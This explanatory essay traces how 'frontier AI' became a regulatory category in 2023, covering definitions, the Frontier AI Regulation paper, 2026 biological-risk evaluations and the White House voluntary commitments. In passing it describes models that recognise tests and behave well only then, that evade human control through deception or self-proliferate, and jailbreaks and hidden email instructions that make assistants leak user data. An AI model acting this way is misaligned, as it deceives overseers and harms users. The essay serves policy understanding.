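# How "frontier AI" became a regulatory category in 2023

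## What did "frontier AI" mean before governments took it up?

Frontier AI means the most advanced general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2023 the phrase spread from AI companies and research institutes into public policy. In July, companies made safety pledges at the White House, and four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum. At the start of November, the British government hosted an international summit on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park. Lawmakers then had to decide which models their rules should cover.

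People who used the phrase "frontier AI" tended to have the same few companies in mind, but they disagreed about what made a model "most advanced". Some counted a model if it matched or beat the best existing ones (a relative definition). Others counted it if its abilities could cause severe harm, such as by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, whatever other models could do (a capability-based definition). Others wanted to set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train it (a compute-based definition). A model can meet one definition and not another, which matters to a company working out whether a rule applies to it.

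### Models that do many things

For most of the field's history, the AI that worked was narrow, meaning that it was built for one task or a small set of tasks. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the structures of proteins, is narrow, and so is a program that plays chess. Narrow systems can still outperform people, and *Managing AI Risks* (2023) named protein folding and strategy games as areas where AI had already done so. But people who spoke of frontier AI in 2023 usually meant systems that were broad as well as new, which left out AlphaFold even though it was at the forefront of its field.

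A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the standard example. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), said that the education charity Khan Academy was trying it out as a tutor, the bank Morgan Stanley had built a chatbot on it to search the firm's wealth management material, and the government of Iceland was using it to help preserve the Icelandic language. The European Union also uses the term "general-purpose". Its draft AI Act at the time, as quoted in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, covered any system usable in applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed".

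The term "foundation model" refers more to how a model is developed. Developers train it on broad data, and they or their customers can then adapt it to many tasks. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a UK government discussion paper, divides this work into two phases. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text, adjusting it slightly after each attempt. Altman compared the result to a phone's auto-complete on a much larger scale. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant or a specialized model.

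The leading general-purpose models of 2023 were foundation models, so the terms "frontier AI" and "foundation model" overlapped heavily. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms, notes that writers often used both terms interchangeably with "generative AI".

### Why developers expected more compute to bring broader abilities

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. By 2023 the leading developers expected that training with more compute would make their models better at almost everything.

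Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, set out the reasoning in *Core views on AI safety*, posted on 8 March 2023. In the mid-2010s some of its future staff noticed that larger systems did consistently better. They plotted the compute behind the largest models and found it growing tenfold a year, or doubling every three to four months. In 2019 several of them made the link between size and performance precise in what they called scaling laws, fitted curves that let a developer forecast how much a model will improve if it is larger and learns from more data. Partly because of those results, the same people led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

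A scaling law of this kind directly describes only prediction error, which is how badly the model guesses the next piece of text. But to predict the next word in a physics textbook, a contract and a computer program, a model has to learn some physics, some law and some programming. Reducing the error across all that text therefore tends to improve many abilities at once, including ones that developers weren't aiming for.

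Anthropic thought past results supported this. In 2019 its founders had thought that logical reasoning, long-term memory or multimodality (handling images as well as text, for example) might be "walls" that more compute could not get past, but by 2023 models had got past several of them. The company estimated that GPT-3 used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, and guessed that the best models of 2023 used 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected compute to grow roughly another thousandfold over the next five years. *Managing AI Risks* similarly said that technology companies had the cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger soon.

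These were a developer's own estimates, and Anthropic hedged them. It did not show how it calculated its compute figures, and it acknowledged that it had relied on intuition to get from compute to human-level ability and that its business might have biased it. Scaling laws help predict overall performance, but Anthropic warned that individual abilities could change suddenly and unpredictably as models grew. A developer could know before training that the next model would be better overall without knowing whether it could do a particular dangerous thing, a problem that became important later in the year.

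### An adjective with a good reputation

People had applied the word "frontier" to technology for decades before governments took up "frontier AI". This history matters legally because courts in many countries read a legal term by its ordinary meaning, as *Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes, and the ordinary meaning of "frontier" has little to do with danger.

In October 2023, Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, researched the phrase for *Frontier AI*, a post on the blog Making Science Public. She found that the Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI" but defined the adjective "frontier" as "at the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology". The dictionary's earliest example, from 1955, is about guided missiles. Another, from 2018, lists artificial intelligence, blockchain and biometrics among "frontier technologies" for tackling development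 and health problems.

She then searched the news database Nexis for "frontier AI" and "frontier artificial intelligence", skimming the results from 2006 onwards, and found the first real uses around 2018. Several came from Chinese news sources. On 12 March 2018 *China Daily* reported a promise by the science minister, Wan Gang, to train researchers for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later *CIO Magazine* described China as ahead in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". A search of Scopus, a database of academic articles, returned nine results for "frontier AI", the earliest a 2019 article by Chinese authors on AI in medicine, and three for "frontier artificial intelligence".

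Nerlich calls these uses quite neutral, which seems right, although the medical article called for ethical rules for the technology and Wan promised research on law and regulation. It is less clear how far they count as uses of the later term. In the *China Daily* sentence "frontier" describes the science issues, and in *CIO Magazine* it could equally describe the research. Neither writer was picking out a class of models. One of the 2019 articles in Scopus, on finance, even counts among the frontier technologies expert systems, which are programs of hand-written rules that were fashionable in the 1980s.

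She also says her search was quick. Nexis returned hundreds of irrelevant results about final and next frontiers, which she only skimmed, and she marked the Chinese finding as needing more research. She left out most of what happened between 2019 and 2023. News archives and journal databases are also poor sources for company blog posts and conversations inside laboratories, where the newer meaning most likely took shape. Her evidence shows only that people were putting "frontier" next to "AI" by 2018, without suggesting that the AI was especially dangerous.

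In American politics, the word "frontier" had positive associations. Vannevar Bush, who ran US wartime research, called science an "endless frontier" in 1945, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "New Frontier", and the proposed Endless Frontier Act borrowed Bush's phrase. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide for people who talk to governments about AI, cites Kennedy's slogan and the Act as signs that the term is well received in Washington. But one person its author consulted associated it with American expansion and colonialism.

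### How the companies used it in the spring of 2023

Anthropic's post of 8 March 2023 has a section on the role of "frontier models" in safety research. The company wrote that it existed in large part because such research needed to be done on "frontier" AI systems. It put the word in quotation marks, perhaps because it did not expect every reader to know it. It did not define the term, but it worried that the most careful researchers might only ever work on systems "far behind the frontier", so the frontier was evidently a leading edge that kept moving. Consistent with this meaning, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, held it back from the public, and begun to release it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

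Danger was a reason for studying frontier models but not part of what defined them. Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety techniques worked only on large models. It said explicitly that the systems of the day posed no imminent concern.

On this reading, a model can drop out of the category without changing or becoming any safer. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* gives the example of GPT-4, which was a frontier model when it came out and would presumably stop being one when a much more powerful GPT-5 arrived.

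Two weeks after Anthropic's post, a well-known open letter drew a similar line without using the word "frontier". *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. According to the institute's newsletter, the signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter called for a halt only to the race towards ever larger models, not to AI development in general.

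The letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was relative to the best model then available. Unlike the frontier in Anthropic's usage, which moves when a better model appears, this threshold was fixed, so if anyone had made it permanent, it would have covered more and more models as the field caught up. The letter also did not explain how to measure a model's power, especially before its training had begun. It came closest when it quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced efforts should at some point agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models, and added that this point had arrived.

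OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post of 24 February 2023, never uses the word "frontier". It refers to "the most advanced efforts" and to training runs "above a certain scale". The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), from March, refers to "state-of-the-art systems like GPT-4", and its *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), from April, refers to "most capable models". When Altman testified in May, he asked senators to consider licensing for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" and did not mention a frontier.

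OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, written by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever and published on 22 May 2023, suggested an agreement to limit how fast "AI capability at the frontier" could grow each year. "Frontier" here meant the outer edge of what AI can do, not a class of models to regulate. They proposed an international authority over any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, which would leave alone companies and open-source projects below the threshold. They judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies.

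Politicians adopted the word "frontier" in both its older and its newer sense. In *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), spoke of "frontier technologies like AI", using the word in its dictionary sense to describe the whole field. A few minutes later he used it in the industry's sense, announcing that his government was working with "the frontier labs" and naming three companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

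### Who coined the term?

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe complained online that the government had let industry set the agenda, and wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Stilgoe, an academic who works on responsible AI, was due to attend the summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked him for the source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in a July 2023 white paper by Markus Anderljung and many others, only a few of them from OpenAI, and he understood that the phrase was older than that. According to Making Science Public, this exchange prompted Nerlich to consult the dictionary.

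Taken literally, Stilgoe's claim does not hold up well. Chinese and American publications with no link to OpenAI had used the words together by 2018. In the narrower sense of a developer's leading models, Anthropic was writing about "frontier models" in March 2023, when OpenAI's own posts mostly used other phrases. Anthropic did not necessarily invent this sense, because its founders had worked at OpenAI, people in a small field pick up each other's vocabulary, and the date of a blog post is weak evidence of who first used a term in conversation. The safest reading is that the newer sense was informal usage among a handful of laboratories and the researchers around them, and that no one can name who coined it. Stilgoe's larger complaint, about industry's influence on the summit, does not depend on who coined the term.

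OpenAI has a better claim to have helped shape the definition. On 12 June 2023, the day of Sunak's speech, the company responded to a consultation by an agency of the US Department of Commerce with OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023). It mainly used the term "highly capable foundation models" and mentioned "frontier AI development" only once. It supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable of these models because they might have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities to pose significant risks to public safety". It proposed licences for models likely to prove more capable than those already shown to be safe, and it called the unique scale of its computing resources a promising basis for deciding who should bear extra obligations. The company did not choose between a comparison with earlier models, a test of danger and a measure of compute.

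Less than a month later, the July white paper defined frontier AI by "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The wording is close to OpenAI's, but OpenAI staff were among the paper's co-authors, so it is impossible to tell from the dates who borrowed from whom.

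## Why did researchers propose a category of potentially dangerous models?

In the spring of 2023, people mostly used "frontier models" to mean the leading AI models. Researchers who worried about large-scale harm from AI wanted the term to identify the models most likely to cause a disaster, so that developers would know which to test hardest and governments would know which to regulate. They made this case in two papers, published in May and July 2023.

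### Testing at the leading edge

In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed that developers test their models for abilities that could lead to disaster. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Anthropic, and the rest at universities, policy institutes and research non-profits.

A general-purpose model develops abilities its developer did not intend, and Shevlane and colleagues worried that these might include hacking, deception or weapons design. People could misuse the model, or it could cause harm on its own if training had given it the wrong goals. The researchers focused on "extreme" risks, meaning damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or an upheaval such as a war between states.

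They expected these risks to concentrate at the frontier in the near term. They "loosely" defined a frontier model as one that came close to or exceeded the average capabilities of the best existing models and differed from other models in its scale, its design or its resulting mix of abilities and behaviour. Capability was a condition because a more capable model does more things well, which gives people more ways to cause harm. That matters because mass harm is difficult, and even well-funded terrorist groups that attempt it often fail. The model also had to be different because researchers understand a new kind of model less well than a familiar one.

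A model had to meet both conditions, so the definition would exclude a close copy of GPT-4 or a weak model with an unusual design. In practice the novelty condition probably excluded little, since almost every new model has a somewhat different mix of abilities from earlier ones. The capability condition was hard to apply. Average capability depends on which tests are included and how they are weighted, as the paper acknowledged in a footnote.

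Neither condition required a model to be dangerous, so a harmless model could still be a frontier model. Danger was a reason to watch the frontier, as it had been for Anthropic in March. As a separate rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had the wrong goals. They listed nine abilities to look for, including cyber-offence, persuasion, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems, and "self-proliferation", the ability to break out of a controlled environment, earn money and buy the computing power to run other AI systems.

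ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. But Shevlane and colleagues warned that tests would miss some risks. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform much better. Some abilities might appear only at a larger scale, so tests on smaller models would not predict them. And a model that could recognize a test might behave well only during the test.

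### From testing to regulation

On 6 July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) went further and argued that governments would have to regulate frontier models. Seven of its 24 authors had also worked on the May paper. The July paper's lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. Three of the six people who set that paper's direction worked for AI companies: Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe at OpenAI and Joslyn Barnhart at Google DeepMind.

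Four authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two listed Google DeepMind, one listed Microsoft, and one listed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, contributed as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks, and two came from the law firm Akin Gump. Individual authors did not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper, and their employers were not committed to any of them, but critics later objected to the industry's role in writing it.

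Many existing and proposed AI rules at the time set requirements for AI used in risky settings, such as policing or power grids. Anderljung and colleagues thought this approach would miss some of the worst risks from frontier models, for three reasons.

"Frontier AI Regulation," a paper published in July 2023, named the "unexpected capabilities problem" as one reason these models are hard to regulate. Like Anthropic, it warned that particular abilities can improve suddenly as models grow. Researchers had seen this with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. A general-purpose model can also attempt so many tasks that no one can test them all. Its abilities keep growing after release as users retrain it on specialized data, connect it to search engines and calculators, or find better ways to prompt it.

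Some researchers had argued that apparent jumps in models' abilities were a "mirage" created by the scoring. If a test gives credit only for an exactly right answer, a model that is getting steadily closer will show no progress and then a leap. Anderljung and colleagues replied that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one people care about, since a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't, and that nobody knew in advance which smoother measure would predict the leap. That seems a fair reply for a regulator's purposes, because even if every ability improves smoothly on some scale, a regulator can't use that scale until someone finds it.

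The deployment safety problem these researchers described is that developers cannot reliably control what a model does once people are using it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in the material a model reads, such as an email telling an AI assistant to hand over its user's data. Often the same ability can be used for good or harm. When training a model, the developer cannot tell whether its persuasive writing will help a company communicate with its staff or help a propagandist spread lies.

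The proliferation problem is that models spread. The most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people can afford to misuse one than to build one. In February 2023 Meta announced its language model LLaMA and gave approved researchers access to its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Competitors also catch up. DeepMind had a model that beat GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. These cases are better evidence that models spread quickly than that their spread is dangerous. DeepMind was a large laboratory, not a criminal group, and "Frontier AI Regulation" says that its examples are not necessarily typical and that some might be benign.

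A developer might release a model without noticing a dangerous ability, users might get past its safeguards, and criminals or hostile governments might obtain a copy that no one could recall. Such people would not follow rules for hospitals or banks. Together, these problems led Anderljung and colleagues to conclude that regulation had to start during a model's development and continue after its release.

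They proposed three building blocks for it:

- **Safety standards**, which AI developers, academics and consumer representatives, among others, would write together and revise often. The authors' first suggestions were risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions that matched the assessed risk, and continued monitoring.
- **Visibility for regulators**, through disclosure requirements, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
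- **Ways to ensure compliance**, from voluntary certification, through a regulator with the power to impose fines, to licences.

A government could require a licence to release a frontier model, much as drug regulators approve medicines before sale. It could also require a licence to develop one, since a thief can steal a model before its release. As precedents for licensing development, the paper cited the US special certificates for experimental aircraft and the US registration scheme for people who handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. It argued that licensing made sense only for the riskiest activities, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, or that industry could capture the regulator.

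### A definition built on "could"

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They had in mind serious physical harm, or disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether from deliberate misuse or by accident. They did not know exactly where to draw the line, but they gave four examples of abilities that might be over it:

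- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each person, with little instruction from a user;
- unprecedented abilities in cyberattack that could cause catastrophic harm;
- evading human control through deception.

The researchers thought no model of the time appeared to have abilities this dangerous. Developers had explicitly tested for some of these abilities, as OpenAI had with GPT-4. The category therefore had no confirmed members when they proposed it, and its definition covered models that "could" have such abilities.

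The researchers included models that were only potentially dangerous because most of the safety practices they proposed have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. A risk assessment that started only after a developer had confirmed a dangerous ability would come too late. Since no one could predict which model would be the first to have such an ability, they thought it prudent for regulators to assume that the next generation of leading foundation models might. They suggested looking for models that advance the state of the art, initially by the amount of computation used in training. The definition is based on danger, but anyone applying it in 2023 would have relied on a comparison with other models or on a compute figure.

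The definition excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. Researchers had once set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Anderljung and colleagues cited this as a sign that the weapons ability on their list was starting to emerge, but their definition excludes the system. They reasoned that someone who builds a model to find poisons intends or at least foresees the harm, so courts can more easily hold that person liable and targeted laws can deal with the case. Frontier AI regulation was for harms that a developer had not planned. The definition still covers a foundation model that someone could adapt into a dangerous specialist.

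They also avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU was using it in its draft AI Act, and they did not want readers to confuse the two concepts. They described frontier AI more narrowly, as systems with general-purpose functions and relatively advanced and novel abilities. The words "relatively" and "novel" bring the description closer to the two conditions in the May paper.

Whether an ability is dangerous also depends on what people can do without it. Anderljung and colleagues would count an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raised the risk of harm. If a library already holds clear instructions for making a weapon, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Better defences would also lower the risk. A model could therefore leave the category without changing, as it could under a relative definition, but because the world had become safer rather than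 because a competitor had released a better model.

### Deciding before anyone can test

A licence to develop a model has to apply before the model exists, so testing the model cannot determine whether it needs one. A company planning a successor to GPT-4 in late 2023, for example, could have tested GPT-4 but not the successor. A reassuring result would have been weak evidence about the larger model, which might have had new capabilities. "Frontier AI Regulation" calls this the "unexpected capabilities problem".

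In an appendix on legal definitions, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a developer should be able to tell before training a model whether the rules will apply, but they admitted that there was "no rigorous method for reliably determining" in advance whether a planned model would have broad and sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They said that their definition was too imprecise for regulation and that none of the alternatives seemed fully satisfying.

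Some of the researchers preferred to define frontier AI development as work that aims at novel and broad capabilities, for example by training a model with more compute than any system already in use. A regulator could apply that definition without first judging whether a model is dangerous. But the definition is less closely tied to public safety, because it would cover a record-breaking but harmless model and miss a dangerous one slightly behind the leaders. For that reason, the paper's main definition includes danger.

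Under the main definition, a regulator must decide which abilities are dangerous enough and which planned models could have them. The appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests two ways to settle the first question. An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous abilities and revise it as technology and society change, though the paper cautions that the list might still be too rigid for the pace of AI, or might grow until it overburdened developers. Alternatively, legislators could set out factors for the regulator to weigh, such as the size and probability of the harm a model would add, perhaps on a scale like that of the UK's National Risk Register. *Frontier AI Regulation* predicts that such estimates would be "exceedingly difficult and contentious".

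Even a perfect list of dangerous abilities cannot show a company which of them a model will have before it is trained. For planned models, "Frontier AI Regulation" considered a threshold for training compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, and a comparison with models that tests had shown to be safe. Under the comparison, rules would apply only to a model that developers expected to outperform the best model known to lack dangerous abilities, so fewer new models would need regulating as more passed the tests. But a new model can perform better with less compute if it has a superior algorithm or dataset, and a regulator would need sensitive company information to judge which differences matter. The comparison also requires someone to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a test can fail to bring out an ability that is there.

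Because any definition would probably cover too many models, the paper called for broad and clear exemptions for those with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, especially to help small companies and universities. This is its most practical suggestion, because it is much easier to be sure that a student's small model is harmless than that a giant one is dangerous. Exemptions do not help regulators decide which of the largest models are dangerous.

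Schuett and Anderljung, who had both co-written the paper, later used a simpler definition. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a book chapter they wrote with colleagues on how to regulate frontier AI, describes it as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced systems". They took the wording and its sources from government documents, so it may reflect a wish to use the same language as policymakers rather than a change of mind. The chapter treats danger as the reason for having rules instead of as part of the definition.

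### What tests can establish now

Developers now test for several of the abilities on the 2023 list, and the largest have published thresholds for them. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. Neither threshold exactly matches the 2023 example, which involved a non-expert developing a new weapon.

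In September 2026 the company applied both thresholds to a model that it released in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, contains more than one kind of evidence on CB-1:

| Test | Result | Anthropic's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, on planning how to acquire a pathogen | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
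| Virology questions that include images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade the screening by companies that make DNA to order | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens, by at least one method |

The model passed the first two benchmarks and missed the third, a test that Anthropic intends to drop because it doubts that a good score means a working design. Two chemistry experts compared the model's help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it zero out of four. Biology experts gave it a median of two, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Reviewers also found dosage figures that were guesses and scaling errors of about a factor of ten. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while those who didn't carried them forward, which is a serious limitation when the threshold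 is about people with little training.

Anthropic concluded that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and that it would treat this model as having passed. The document's summary is firmer, stating that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In July Anthropic had made the same choice for Claude Opus 5, which was not its most capable model. Treating a model as having an ability that no one can rule out is very close to what Anderljung and colleagues meant by "could". However, Anthropic made its decision with a finished model to test, while the white paper called for a decision before training.

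In June 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to the company's policy. In assessing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic pointed to the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would notice.

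One of its exercises shows how close the judgment was. Five teams, each pairing a biologist who had a doctorate with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

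By November the company was assessing Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes graders who estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' submissions in a similar exercise, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what number would have changed the answer. This is a real weakness, because a threshold defined in words and assessed through a wide mixture of tests and expert opinions leaves the decision to the judgement of a developer that has a product to release.

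OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biological evaluations for the company's "High" and "Critical" levels. OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, also tested the larger of the two models, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models rather than a leap. SecureBio also found that an early version, with an outer layer of filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time.

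The evidence on cyberattack is much clearer. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, was the first that the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). This is at least close to the cyber ability on the 2023 list. It is also easier to establish, because testers can run an attack program and see whether it works. Nobody can run the final test of a biological weapon, and even if a model gives good answers, someone still has to do the laboratory work.

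Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied that last step directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Both groups took a four-hour course on using such models, then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked with a harmless stand-in for the virus, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

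Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

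This result does not prove that the models gave no dangerous help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The tasks left out some of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the participants were inexperienced at getting good results from AI. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over its design.

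Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a right answer. However, AI made no clear difference on one set of long virology problems. Together, the two studies suggest that the models of the time were far better at supplying knowledge than laboratory skill, and that a high score on a virology test overstates what a beginner could do with the model.

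It is uncertain how far that holds for the latest models, because trials like this take too long to keep up with new models. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and the results came out in February 2026. By November 2026, the companies were deciding on Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

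## What did the companies promise in July 2023, and for which models?

On 21 July 2023, two weeks after *Frontier AI Regulation* argued for binding rules, President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight voluntary commitments, which they intended to keep "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

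The full text, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), lists eight promises in a few pages. Five apply to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope", and the other three are general.

| What the companies promised | Limited to models in scope? |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders test models for risks such as weapons development, cyberattack and bias | Yes |
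| Share information about risks and safety practices with each other and with governments | No |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and insiders | Yes |
| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | Yes |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognize them | Yes |
| Publish reports on what models can and cannot do, and on their risks | Yes |
| Do research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | No |
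| Build frontier AI systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change | No |

The testing in the first row is what developers call red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out how it could cause harm.

### Promises about the next model

The scope clause limited the five promises to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A new model would have to be more powerful than released models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The promises therefore did not cover the products people were using in July 2023.

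Three days later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published staff comments titled *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In them, CNAS researcher Tim Fist pointed out that the commitments would not apply to any system no more capable than GPT-4, which he called the best general-purpose system of the day. For example, the commitments would not have required Amazon to publish a safety report on a greatly improved Titan, as long as it remained less capable than GPT-4.

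Fist still thought the announcement was meaningful, because the seven companies included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier models. He said the commitments did not seem to cover narrow systems. He wanted rules for those too, but thought it would be nearly impossible to get promises from everyone able to build one. He was probably right that most narrow systems were not covered, although the mention of DALL-E 2 suggests that an image generator only had to be more powerful than other image generators to be in scope.

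The word "current" in the clause is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the threshold is fixed, like the one in the open letter that called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Every later model that beat GPT-4 would be in scope, including cheap ones released years afterwards. If "current" means the date of each new release, only models that set a record are in scope, and a close second would be exempt. The list of named models supports the first reading, and the word "frontier" supports the second. The difference hardly mattered in 2023, when almost nothing had beaten GPT-4, but it mattered more with every new generation of models.

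"Overall more powerful" is also vague. A model might write better code than GPT-4 but worse essays, and the companies did not agree on a test or appoint anyone to judge. In practice, each company decided for itself whether its models were in scope.

Other critics focused on what the companies had not promised. According to the White House, the companies would release model weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, called this "a gaping hole" because anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Meta had released its Llama 2 models a few days before the announcement, and an uncensored version of one appeared online within a day. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had not explained how they would decide whether to release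 weights. The companies also had not promised to act on their test results, so a company could find a serious problem, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

### A different yardstick in September

In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), contains the same eight promises but has a new scope clause. It covers models that are more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company" signing.

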